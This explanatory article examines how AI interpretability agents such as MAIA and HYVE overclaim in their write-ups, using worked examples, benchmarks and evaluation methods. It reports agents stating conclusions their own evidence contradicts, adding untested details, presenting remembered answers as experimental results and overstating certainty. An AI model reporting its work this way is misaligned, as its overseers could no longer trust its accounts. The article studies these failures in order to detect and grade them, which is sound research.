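# Overclaiming and miscalibrated confidence in explanations produced by interpretability agents

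## How an interpretability agent arrives at an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers break a trained network into parts, propose what each part does and test the proposals. The work is slow, and in recent years researchers have given parts of it to language models. An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses and runs experiments on another network and writes an explanation from the results. The explanation is in ordinary prose, and readers cannot tell from the wording alone which statements rest on an experiment. An agent overclaims when it claims more, generalizes further or expresses more certainty than the evidence it gathered supports. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) uses "agentic interpretability" in a different sense,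 for a conversation in which a model helps a person understand that same model.

### Neurons, heads, features and circuits

Most of the networks that interpretability agents study are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and updates those numbers layer by layer until the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. At each position, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and copies information mostly from the heavily weighted ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the numbers at each position separately. It consists of neurons, units that each output one number, called an activation, which is high for some inputs and low for others. The component an agent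 has to explain can be a neuron, a head or a whole MLP layer.

Single neurons are awkward units to explain because many respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, reports the same problem with attention heads. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in the space of activations. Each feature is a pattern across many neurons that researchers treat as one unit. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. *SAGE* (2025) defines explaining a feature as describing in words the input patterns that activate it. A dictionary may hold 16,000 features, too many to label easily by hand, and some of them also respond to several distinct patterns.

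A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out a task. The best-known example performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 predicts "Mary". Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) summarize the published account of this circuit in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the end of the sentence.

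### From one-shot labels to experiments

In one-shot labeling, the older way of automating explanations, a script collects data about a component, typically the inputs that activate it most, and a language model reads the data once and writes a description without running any experiments. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes an early version in which GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for neurons in GPT-2.

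The method takes little compute and is still in use. In the pipeline from *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a model receives up to five top-activating samples and writes one sentence that completes "this neuron activates for". The prompt requires the sentence to be specific, with "no hedging", so the model cannot report that the samples are inconclusive without breaking the instructions. A second prompt then checks the sentence against new activating samples and randomly chosen negatives. Random negatives make this check lenient. If a neuron responds only to tennis balls, the label "round objects" may well pass, because few random images will prominently show another round object.

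*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) argued that labels of this sort were useful almost only as hypotheses. Its agent, MAIA, was an early attempt to test such hypotheses as well as generate them. MAIA extended a text-only agent that some of the same researchers had introduced in 2023 alongside FIND, a benchmark of functions with known behavior. It ran on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, and studied vision networks by writing short Python programs. A program could fetch the 15 images in a standard dataset that most activated a neuron, generate new images from a text prompt, or edit existing ones. If a neuron seemed to respond to bow ties, MAIA could generate images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child and compare the activations. It then revised its hypothesis and ran more programs until it had an answer.

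MAIA's designers tried to limit confirmation bias by letting it pass images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V that had no record of earlier experiments, so that the working hypothesis would not influence the description. Rott Shaham and colleagues reported that MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from small samples. The image generator also sometimes failed to follow the instruction when asked for a flagpole without a flag. If the agent misses such a failure, it interprets the result as if the flag had been removed.

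GPT-4V is long out of date, but later agents follow the same pattern. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), the agent starts with a concept and looks for the matching feature. It writes up to 64 probe texts per request, checks which features activate, revises its texts and candidates, and submits one feature. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HYVE, an agent that takes the components of a circuit one at a time through observation, hypothesis and validation.

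### What the tools can show

Observational tools record what a component does on given inputs without changing the component. A list of highest-activating examples shows which inputs activate a component most strongly, but it omits weaker activations and kinds of input missing from the dataset. An attention pattern gives the weights that a head assigns to each token. It shows where the head takes information from but not what information it passes on, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites research suggesting that attention patterns can often be misleading.

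The logit lens translates intermediate numbers into words. For a hidden state h, the list of numbers at some point inside the network, it computes

p = softmax(W_U · LN(h))

where LN is the network's final normalization step, W_U is the matrix that turns the last layer's numbers into a score for each token, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the network would make if it jumped from that point straight to its output. Later layers may amplify that prediction or cancel it, so a striking logit-lens reading is compatible with a component that has little effect on the answer.

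Causal interventions change a component's activity and measure what happens to the output. Ablation removes the component's contribution, for instance by replacing its output with an average value. Activation patching replaces it with the value the same component takes on a different prompt. The usual measurement is the change in the probability of the correct token:

Δ = p_patched − p_clean

Haklay and colleagues tell their agent how to interpret the sign of Δ. A negative Δ means that the component was helping the correct prediction, and a positive Δ means that it was hindering it. If Δ is zero, the component may have no influence, or the two prompts may have given it the same relevant information, and only further prompts can separate these cases. The second prompt also determines what the experiment tests. If a patch from a sentence about other people makes one of their names more likely,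 the component was carrying the identity of a name. A patch from a sentence with the same names in another order tests whether it was carrying a name's position.

An agent can also experiment on the input by editing images or writing probe texts. These experiments can establish what makes a neuron or feature activate. Finding out whether the rest of the network uses that activation requires intervening on the component itself.

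### A run on one attention head

Haklay and colleagues built an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model. It receives 20 example prompts for a task, the name of one component in the circuit, and precomputed attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten of the prompts. In each round it analyzes the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses, and requests new experiments, stating the purpose of each. A separate program runs the experiments and returns the output. The agent's instructions require patching and tell it to separate correlational observations from causally verified mechanisms in its final answer. The agent decides when to stop. Across six published circuits, it averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

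One published run concerns head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a name mover head in the IOI circuit. In the starting data, the head's attention at the final "to" was mostly on the person who was not giving anything, with a weight of 0.81 on "Joseph" when Gregory was the giver and 0.87 on "Ryan" when Kenneth was. In the logit lens, the attended name was the most likely next token, often with a probability above 0.9.

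The agent proposed five hypotheses about the head. The head might find recipients in sentences about giving, find the other person in a pair more generally, track whoever came first in "X and Y", follow a simple rule about positions, or combine meaning and syntax. To tell these apart, the agent asked for a patching experiment and for sentences with other verbs ("talked to", "listened to"), with the names reversed, and with three people.

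The agent's final hypothesis was that the head performs "human recipient identification" in social contexts. Under this hypothesis, the head attends to the person who is not acting, promotes that person's name, prefers the first-mentioned candidate if there are several, and does not respond to companies or celestial bodies. The core of the hypothesis agrees with the published account, but some of the other details are harder to trace to an experiment.

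### Where a claim can outrun its evidence

The starting prompts in such a run all follow one sentence pattern, so the agent can mistake a regularity of that pattern for a property of the attention head. The agent also has to produce hypotheses after every batch of results, even though the results may contain no regularity to explain.

Hypotheses can also come from the model's memory rather than the data. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without showing it any experiments, it listed the main groups of heads with their roles and placed head 9.9 among the name movers. The researchers also deliberately degraded the experimental results, and heavy noise made the explanations worse, so the model was not relying on memory alone. Still, a correct sentence in the write-up might depend little on the experiments that precede it.

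A test tends to cover only part of a hypothesis. For example, "finds human recipients in social interactions" contains separate claims about people, recipients and social settings, and a sentence with a new verb tests only some of them. If the result matches the prediction, the agent may count the whole hypothesis as confirmed.

The agent then writes its explanation. In its final text on head 9.9, it says the head's specialization "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its tools could test. It says the head predicts social interactions with "high accuracy across diverse prompts", although the tools return attention weights and token probabilities, not accuracy scores. It reports that "ablation" lowers the probability of the correct answer by 0.08 to 0.16, but the toolkit has no ablation function, so the figure presumably comes from patching. It also says the head encodes position or structure,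 not the identity of a name, because patching did not transfer specific names. This conflicts with the logit-lens result in the same write-up, where the head's output points to one particular name with near certainty. The agent had the evidence to notice the conflict but wrote both statements in the same confident tone.

Explanations can move even further from the data after the agent has finished. In this system, Claude Opus 4.1 sorts the finished descriptions into groups and summarizes what each group does, without any new experiments. These broader summaries can therefore build on unsupported claims in the descriptions of individual components.

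### Planted ground truth

Comparing an agent's explanation with a published one is a weak check on the agent's process. The agent may remember the publication, and the publication may be wrong or incomplete. In a version of the IOI circuit in another model, Pythia-160M, earlier researchers had labeled one head a "previous-token head". When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. They also had Claude Opus 4.1 write descriptions in a single pass from a fixed set of tool outputs. These descriptions matched the published ones about as well as the agent's did, so the comparison did not reflect the agent's extra testing.

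Researchers can avoid the problem by building a function or mechanism into a test system, so that they know the correct explanation before the agent starts. To test MAIA, Rott Shaham and colleagues made 85 synthetic neurons out of image-recognition software. Some responded to one concept (stripes), some to either of two concepts (trains or instruments), and some to one concept only when another was present (a dog with a leash). The researchers could then compare MAIA's description of each neuron with the neuron's definition.

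For language-style networks, the construction starts from a short program, which a compiler called Tracr turns into the weights of a transformer. Another project, InterpBench, retrains the transformer so that its weights and activations resemble those of a naturally trained network while each component keeps its role. Khan and colleagues annotated 84 such circuits with the role of every component. One circuit computes the running fraction of the letter "x" in a sequence. For c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP layer flags each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the flags. If an agent reports that the MLP layer flags "x" only near the start of a sequence, an evaluator can mark that condition as invented, because the program doesn't contain it, and still give credit for the rest.

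These test systems are simpler than the ones agents study in practice. The annotated circuits have fewer than two components on average, and the synthetic neurons cover only concepts that the recognition software can reliably detect. The planted answer is also incomplete, because the program specifies what the MLP layer computes but not how individual neurons contribute. A statement about one neuron could therefore be true and still go beyond what the agent tested. An evaluator has to read the record of the experiments alongside the explanation to catch this.

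## What counts as claiming too much

Whether a claim is an overclaim depends on the evidence the agent gathered for it, so a reader cannot judge the claim without knowing what the agent tested. "This neuron fires on fruit words" is an overclaim if the agent tried only two sentences about apples, but a reasonable summary if it tried several hundred fruit words in many kinds of text.

James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, apply the same idea to papers by human researchers. They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers and had language models compare the wording of each claim with the evidence in the rest of the paper. The models scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), on a continuous scale because a claim can exceed its evidence by a little or a lot. The researchers describe overstated claims as "rarely outright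 false". Two human raters scored a sample of 30 claims and agreed fairly well with the models (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### The fruit neuron

Suppose researchers plant a neuron in a test network that fires only on words for fruit. An agent that doesn't know this rule writes twelve prompts, all lines from recipes, and records the neuron's activation on each. Six lines mention a fruit (lemon, lime, apple, cherry, strawberry, mango), and the neuron fires on all six, slightly more strongly on lemon and lime. It doesn't fire on the other six, which mention ingredients such as onion, honey and flour. The agent never intervenes on the neuron. It might then write any of four reports: "fires on fruit", "fires on citrus fruit", "makes the model write recipes", or "fires on fruit in recipes; other text untested".

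"Fires on fruit" matches the planted rule exactly, but it is broader than the evidence supports. A neuron that responded to fruit only as an ingredient, and ignored an orchard in a novel, would have produced the same twelve results. The agent assumed that the neuron would respond to fruit in other text as it did in recipes. This was true because the researchers had built the neuron that way, but the agent had not checked it.

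"Fires on citrus fruit" claims too much, even though it covers only some fruits. Readers expect a description of a neuron to mark the boundary of what the neuron responds to, so "citrus" implies that other fruits do not set it off. The readings for apple, cherry, strawberry and mango contradict this. The agent presumably added "citrus" because the readings for lemon and lime were slightly higher. Even "fires most strongly on citrus fruit" would rest on two readings, and another pair of sentences might reverse the order.

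"Makes the model write recipes" is a causal claim based on observational data. To support it, the agent would have to switch the neuron on while the model is writing about something else and count how often it writes a recipe. The agent has not even shown a correlation between the neuron and recipes, because all twelve prompts were recipes, with no other text for comparison, and the neuron did not activate on half of them.

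The explanation "Fires on fruit in recipes; other text untested" stays close to the results. It still generalizes from the six fruit words tested to all others, but the six are varied, and readers can see that the agent tested only recipes.

An agent can also attach too much certainty to any of these claims. Suppose it adds "99% confident" to the careful report, meaning it is 99% sure that the neuron fires on nearly every fruit word in recipes. A neuron that missed one fruit word in five would still fire on all of six randomly chosen fruit words about a quarter of the time, since 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26. Six hits out of six therefore support the claim but are far from ruling out such a neuron.

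Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report a starker case in *The Story is Not the Science*. They asked an AI research agent to replicate the IOI circuit, and it concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis it was testing. But its own check had shown that the circuit alone retained −4.2% of the full model's performance, whereas a successful circuit would have retained most of it.

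### Causal wording

The gap between "fires on" and "makes" is one step on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies to interpretability. The ladder's three rungs are association (whether A goes together with B), intervention (whether changing A changes B) and counterfactuals (whether, for one particular input, changing A would have changed B). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

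Joshi and colleagues also assign common interpretability terms to the rungs. "Activates on" and "predicts" are associational, and "mediates" and "causally affects" are interventional. "Encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" go on the top rung, because readers can take them to mean that the component is necessary or that no other mechanism does the job. An agent that writes "encodes the concept of fruit" after twelve activation readings has therefore made a claim two rungs above its evidence.

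An intervention would not justify every causal claim either. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers change the activations in one layer and the model refuses more often, they have shown that the change affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, because other routes through the network may also produce refusals. Likewise, if switching on the fruit neuron did produce more recipes, the agent could report that effect for the prompts it tried, but the experiment would not show whether the model ordinarily relies on the neuron to write recipes.

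Human researchers often use the stronger words. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of 185 claims used wording from a higher rung than the method could support. The share drops to 47% without the cases that rest only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit", which may mean "the circuit we found". Claude Opus 4.5 did the first round of coding. When seven models, including Opus 4.5, classified the same claims separately, they agreed only moderately on the size of the gap (an alpha of 0.56). Joshi and colleagues warn against treating either percentage as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

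The coders also gave no credit for hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Under the definition used here, hedges matter because they lower a claim's certainty, but the coders noted an explicit hedge in only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap. Language models learn from this literature, so an agent that writes "encodes" may be following the field's habits, and a reader can't distinguish that from a considered causal claim.

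### Being right and being supported

An agent can be wrong without overclaiming. Suppose the planted rule makes the neuron fire on every fruit word except "quince". An agent tests 40 fruits in 300 prompts taken from recipes, news, novels and computer code, but none of the prompts mentions a quince. It reports that the neuron very probably fires on fruit words in general. The statement is false, but the agent did not overclaim, because its evidence supported the confidence it stated.

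The reverse case is harder. Suppose the researchers published the planted rule, and the agent's underlying model was trained on it. The agent now tests twelve recipe lines that contain no fruit, the neuron doesn't fire on any of them, and the agent writes "fires on fruit". The answer is correct, but the experiments contributed nothing to it, because a neuron that fires on dog breeds, or one that never fires, would give the same results. Something like this could happen in practice. Haklay and colleagues' agent could recite the IOI circuit from memory, but they report that it did not mention recognizing the task while it was analyzing the components.

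Memory seems to count as evidence too. A researcher who repeats a finding from a reliable paper has a good reason to believe it, and perhaps the agent does as well. An agent that wrote "published work describes this as a fruit neuron; my own tests were uninformative" would not be overclaiming. It overclaims when it presents a remembered answer as the result of experiments, because a reader will then count the report as independent confirmation of the published finding. The report also does not depend on the actual rule. If the researchers had secretly changed the rule to dog breeds, the agent would have seen the same twelve silent readings and written the same sentence.

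Khan and colleagues similarly hold that even a correct description needs causal validation before anyone accepts it as a mechanistic explanation. They ran their own agent, HYVE, without its validation stage, so that its first hypothesis went straight into the final explanation. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, this version's component descriptions scored 0.45 out of 1 for quality, against 0.46 for the full agent, so a grader could hardly have told from the scores which agent had tested its hypotheses. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the drop was larger, from 0.58 to 0.51. Khan and colleagues treat the shortened version only as a diagnostic because it skips validation.

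### What accuracy leaves out

An evaluator can use a planted answer to check whether an explanation is correct. The fruit neuron shows how different that can be from whether the explanation fits its evidence.

| Report | Against the planted rule | Against the twelve prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "Fires on fruit" | Correct | Scope too wide |
| "Fires on citrus fruit" | Wrong boundary | Unsupported detail |
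| "Makes the model write recipes" | Not settled by the rule | Causal claim without an intervention |
| "Fires on fruit in recipes; other text untested" | Correct but incomplete | Supported |

A grader who has only the planted rule will rank "fires on fruit" first and may well mark down the careful report for being incomplete. An agent graded this way scores higher if it leaves out the limits of its evidence. The grader will also see that "citrus" is wrong but won't know why. If a software fault had returned zeros for apple, cherry, strawberry and mango, "fires on citrus fruit" would have been a fair reading of bad data.

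To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs the experiment log: the prompts, code, raw results and failed attempts. The evaluator can see only from the log that all twelve prompts were recipes. The agent's summary is not enough, because an agent might write that it tested forty prompts when it ran twelve.

Bai and colleagues measured how much this access matters. They built an evaluator on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 by an AI research agent and 10 by people. The evaluator used a checklist to assess, among other things, whether the conclusions matched the recorded results and whether the main results included a measure of uncertainty. It agreed with human experts on more than 80% of judgments when it had the plan, the code and the ability to rerun experiments. Agreement fell to about 45% on average for versions that could read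 only the final report or could not run the code. These restricted versions also gave failing marks to too many projects, so an evaluator without the log may wrongly fault careful agents as well as miss careless ones. The study is small, its three experts helped write the paper, and each project was judged by only one of them.

Khan and colleagues show how to grade support separately from correctness. For 17 of the 163 components in their test circuits, human raters scored HYVE's hypotheses from 0 to 2 by how well they followed from the agent's observations. The raters separately scored whether the agent's next planned experiment could count for or against the hypothesis, regardless of whether the hypothesis was true. If the fruit agent planned to test "fires on fruit" on another twelve recipes, it should score poorly on this second measure, because recipes can't show whether the neuron fires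 on fruit in other kinds of text.

The evaluator also needs the agent's stated confidence. "Fires on fruit, 60% confident" and "fires on fruit, 99% confident" have the same content, but the second needs much stronger evidence. An evaluator can seldom tell from a single claim whether its percentage was right, so they have to collect many claims and check how often those made at 60% turn out to be true.

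Repeated runs help detect invented detail. Haklay and colleagues found substantial variation between runs of the same agent. Suppose an evaluator gives the fruit agent the same twelve results ten times, and it writes "citrus fruit" in three reports and "tropical fruit" in two. The evidence was identical each time, so the added detail must come from somewhere else. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that a detail came from the results, because an agent that remembers the answer will repeat it every time. New experiments with fresh prompts test whether the neuron's readings hold up, which is a separate question.

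### The objection from simplification

Every explanation simplifies, and every general statement goes beyond the cases that support it. If this counted as overclaiming, every explanation would overclaim, and the term would not distinguish one explanation from another.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, addresses a related criticism, that methods for explaining opaque AI models should be dismissed because they are necessarily false. She points out that science is full of useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted, and the map of the London Underground draws winding tunnels as tidy lines. Other distortions do harm. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms traveled much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the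 pollution, and the cut-off was later dropped. Sullivan concludes that whether a distortion is acceptable depends on its purpose, its limits and the context in which people use it.

One reply is that in both of these examples, somebody knows the fuller story and leaves part of it out. The people who drew the Underground map could find out where the tunnels run, and they left out the bends because passengers don't need them. Physicists know that particles interact, but they ignore the interactions at low pressure and high temperature, where they hardly matter, and use other laws when the pressure is high. An agent that writes "fires on fruit" after reading twelve recipes doesn't know whether this holds for novels or news reports. It is filling a gap in its knowledge, and its wording hides the gap.

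The fruit agent would have made a real simplification if it had measured a faint response to the word "jam" and written "fires on fruit (weak responses to related words omitted)". The reader would then know that something was missing and could ask for it. But declaring a simplification does not always make it acceptable. The 5 km cut-off would have misled people about farms even if every page of the Dutch report had mentioned it, because the distance that nitrogen travels directly affects who is responsible for it. An agent may leave out details that make no difference to the reader's purpose, and it should say when it has done so.

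The other half of the objection concerns generalization, and it is partly right. Even "fires on fruit in recipes" extends a finding from six words to hundreds. Any finite set of tests would leave some extrapolation, and agents should still report more than lists of readings. But extending the claim from six varied fruits to other fruits in the same kind of text is a modest step, while extending it from recipes to all text is a large one that twelve recipe lines provide no evidence for or against. The boundary between modest and large steps is not sharp, which is a good reason to grade overclaiming by degree, as James and colleagues do.

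How much an agent must spell out also depends on its readers. Specialists may take any sentence about a neuron to apply only to the inputs tested, and may read "the circuit" as "the circuit we found". Leaving out these qualifiers is defensible in a paper with a methods section, but much harder to defend in a one-line label in a dictionary of 16,000 features, where the user doesn't see the experiments.

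### Vague explanations

An agent could avoid overclaiming altogether by writing something like "responds to some food-related words". The twelve results fully support this description, and it is true of the planted neuron, but it is nearly useless. It doesn't tell a reader whether the neuron will fire on "onion", although the agent had tested that word. "Fires on fruit in recipes; other text untested" predicts that the neuron will fire on "pineapple" but not on "onion", so a single further experiment could prove it wrong.

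An evaluator who counts only overclaims will favor agents that say very little, and an agent that writes nothing will get a perfect score. The evaluator also needs to score separately how much an explanation tells the reader, for instance by measuring how well someone can predict a neuron's activity on new inputs from the explanation alone.

Vague wording can also claim too much. "Plays a role in recipe writing" is a causal claim, and the agent has no more evidence for it than for "makes the model write recipes". "Responds to food", without the word "some", suggests a response to onion and flour, which the agent's own readings rule out.

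## Details and causes that were never tested

An explanation made of several clauses is true only if every clause is true. Suppose an agent reports that an attention head looks for people's names, ignores any name that occurs twice, and copies the remaining name to the end of the sentence. Suppose also that its evidence supports these clauses with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and that the clauses are independent of one another. The probability that the whole explanation is true is then

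0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336

or about 34%. A reader who checks the clauses one at a time will find each of them more likely true than false, yet the explanation as a whole is probably wrong.

Clauses about the same component are rarely independent. If they tend to be true together, their joint probability can be as high as 0.6, the probability of the least likely clause. If they tend to exclude one another, it can be as low as 0.1 (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 − 2). An extra clause never makes the explanation more likely to be true, though it may well make the agent sound better informed.

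If an experiment raises the probability that the first clause is correct from 0.8 to 0.99 and has no bearing on the others, the probability that the whole explanation is correct rises only from 34% to about 42%. If experiments raise all three clauses to 0.95, that probability reaches 86%. Each clause therefore needs its own test, and an agent that can't test a clause should drop it or mark it as a guess. Otherwise it over-specifies, adding details that no observation or test supports.

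### One verdict for several claims

Khan and colleagues designed their agent, HYVE, around testing, so its records show how untested clauses stay in explanations despite that testing. In June 2026 they published its results on AgenticInterpBench, their benchmark of 84 annotated circuits. The circuits contain 163 components, of which 120 are MLP layers and 43 are attention heads. Each component has a description of its role and one of five tags. An indicator detects a property of a token, an aggregator summarizes several positions, for example as a count, a router copies content from one position to another, a mapper transforms each position separately, and a combiner merges two or more signals.

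The benchmark leaves out the two IOI circuits in the collection it draws on, because a model might remember them. But a model can also guess an algorithm it doesn't remember. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about a circuit that tracks which object is in which box. The model showed no sign of knowing the published findings, but it guessed an algorithm much like the published one without running an experiment. Small algorithmic tasks with unfamiliar circuits make such guesses harder, though perhaps not impossible.

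For each component, the agent plans an observation, writes code to inspect activations or attention, and summarizes the results. It then writes a hypothesis, which should state what the component computes, which positions or tokens it works on, and what it contributes to later parts of the network. A hypothesis that follows the prompt's instructions therefore makes at least three claims. In the validation stage, the agent plans and runs an experiment that must include a causal intervention. It then returns one verdict on the whole hypothesis, "support" or "refute", and must choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous. After a refutation, it names the claim that failed and writes a new hypothesis, for up to three rounds.

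The loop works well when the experiment matches the claim. In the circuit that computes the running fraction of the letter "x", HYVE with Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared an MLP layer's outputs for different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 units from the outputs for other letters, which were at most 0.07 apart from each other. The agent hypothesized that the layer flags each "x". It tested this by replacing the layer's output at an "x" position with its output for another letter, and by doing the reverse at a position without an "x". The normalized effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 would normally mean that the network behaved as if the letter had changed.

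The next component in the circuit is an attention head that averages these flags over all positions so far. One HYVE description of the head gets the running fraction right but adds that the head attends preferentially to the "x" positions, when the planted head weights all positions equally. For the sequence c, x, a, the flags are 0, 1, 0, and equal weights give the correct 1/3. A head that favored the "x" would output too high a fraction, such as 1/2 if it put half its weight there.

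Khan and colleagues discuss a test plan for this head that could not have caught the mistake. The plan was to replace the head's output with its average value and check whether the damage varied with the running fraction. If it did, that would show that the head contributes to the fraction, but the result would look much the same whether or not the head favored "x". The agent could have checked whether the head favored "x" by reading its attention weights.

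### Grounded hypotheses, partial tests

Khan and colleagues' hand ratings for 17 components from 10 tasks give an idea of how common such gaps are. They ran HYVE on three proprietary models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and on Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a smaller model with public weights. A middle score of 1 meant that the agent's observation supported only part of the hypothesis, or that the plan tested it indirectly or incompletely.

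| Model | Grounding (0–2) | Test plan (0–2) | Code runs without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 62% |

The first two columns cover the 17 components, and the last covers the whole benchmark. Each of the three proprietary models wrote 16 fully grounded hypotheses and one that was partly grounded. Only 7 of Qwen-3-Coder's 17 hypotheses (41.2%) were fully grounded. It often began with a valid but generic observation and then added specific details, such as the role of one neuron or a rule about positions. All four models lost more points on the test plans than on the hypotheses.

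Seventeen components is a small sample, so a score of 16 out of 17 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 71% to nearly 100%. A single author rated the grounding and could see the planted roles, which may have made correct hypotheses look better supported than they were. Two people rated the test plans, but they agreed only modestly (a weighted kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the published score is the lower of their two ratings. The ranking is more reliable than the scores. Two language models scored every test plan in the benchmark and ranked the four models in the same order, from GPT-5.4 at 1.85 to Qwen-3-Coder at 0.76.

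One published example, from a circuit that detects spam keywords, has both faults. For the words "Hi", "offer", "free", the circuit outputs "not spam", "spam", "spam". Its MLP layer checks each word against a list and flags any match at that word's position. The agent observed that the layer's activations were strong and stable across positions and that a few neurons accounted for most of them. It then hypothesized that the layer detects position-specific spam patterns by aggregating features from previous tokens.

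This hypothesis makes claims about spam, positions and aggregation. The observation suggests at most that the layer is active and that a few neurons matter. It doesn't support the aggregation claim, and "stable across positions" if anything counts against "position-specific". An MLP layer also processes each position separately, so an attention head would have had to gather the earlier tokens first. Perhaps the model drew on a general idea of how spam filters work, in which context matters.

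The agent planned to patch the layer's output at the spam positions, replace the activity of neuron 31 with its average, and look for a drop in performance. A drop would be good evidence that the layer helps detect spam, but it would not test the aggregation claim, because a layer that checks each word on its own would produce the same drop. The agent could have tested that claim by keeping the word "free" fixed, changing the words before it, and checking whether the layer's output at "free" changed. Khan and colleagues gave both the hypothesis and the plan 1 point out of 2.

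In another example, the circuit multiplies each number in a list by the length of the list. The agent saw that different neurons were strongest at different positions and hypothesized that the layer "applies a non-linear transformation to each token". It proposed ablating the top three neurons and testing neuron 84 for a causal effect. Neither experiment could show whether the transformation is non-linear, and the plan scored 0.

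### After three failed rounds

If the third hypothesis also fails, HYVE keeps it as what Khan and colleagues call a tentative explanation and moves on to the next component. That label does not carry over into the final report. The published prompt for the classification stage lists the hypotheses under the heading "Validated hypotheses" and requires a tag and a one-sentence description for each component. The prompt for the closing summary begins with the statement that all components have been validated. Neither prompt has a field for a component's status. Unless the program adds a warning to the text of a hypothesis, these prompts give the model no way to distinguish explanations that passed a test from those that didn't.

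The missing status matters because the agent's own validation stage did not support the surviving hypothesis. The experiment may have contradicted it or given an ambiguous result, or the code may have crashed on every attempt and given no result. GPT-5.4 wrote the best test plans, but only about half of its code ran, and it left more components unresolved than either of the other proprietary models. The final report would state what each of these components does in a plain sentence, in the same form as the one about the MLP layer that flags "x".

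HYVE has a cautious rule for ambiguous results, but its final stage undoes it. A simple partial remedy would be to add a third field that could read "supported", "contradicted", "ambiguous" or "not run", since the program already has most of this information in its logs. Khan and colleagues similarly recommend that incomplete or failed experiments remain visible to human reviewers. However, a status field would record only the verdict on the whole hypothesis, so in the spam example, a drop in performance would have marked all three claims as "supported".

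### Signals read as causes

HYVE's agent runs interventions because its instructions require them. To see what happens without that requirement, Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same background information as HYVE but no prescribed stages. Claude Code ran a causal intervention in only 15 of them. In 12 it relied on observations alone, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without ever loading the network.

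These shortcuts did not hurt Claude Code's description of the overall task, which was as accurate as HYVE's (0.767 for both). The four cases without a network help explain why. Anyone who sees 2, 4, 6 become 6, 12, 18 can guess the rule without knowing which layer does the multiplying. HYVE's summary prompt has the same weakness, since it tells the model to go by the examples wherever they conflict with the mechanisms it found. However, HYVE scored higher than Claude Code on the tags and descriptions of individual components.

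The count of 15 in 31 reflects what Claude Code chose to do, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was clearly able to run interventions when HYVE required them. But an explanation of what a component does in a circuit is a causal claim, and Claude Code had no causal evidence in more than half of the cases. Joshi and colleagues list the same error as common among human researchers, who assume that a model uses information because it can be read out of a layer.

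Khan and colleagues designed a test to catch this error, using a circuit from a naturally trained model. Meta's language model Llama-3-8B can add three numbers from a prompt such as "12+30+45=". Earlier researchers had located a sparse circuit for the task, and Khan and colleagues selected ten components. Five are attention heads that carry the three numbers to the end of the prompt. The other five are three MLP layers and two attention heads from later in the network, and four of these matter very little to the result.

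The reference roles come from interventions on each component over 99 prompts that the model answered correctly. For the five later components, the logit lens gives almost the opposite result from removing the component.

| Component | Correct answer near the top of the logit lens | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 20 | 5.1% of prompts (top 5) | 0.737 |
| MLP, layer 29 | 39.4% (top 5) | 1.000 |
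| MLP, layer 31 | 56.6% (top 5) | 0.990 |
| Head 3, layer 26 | 39.4% (top 3) | 1.000 |
| Head 18, layer 28 | 45.5% (top 3) | 1.000 |

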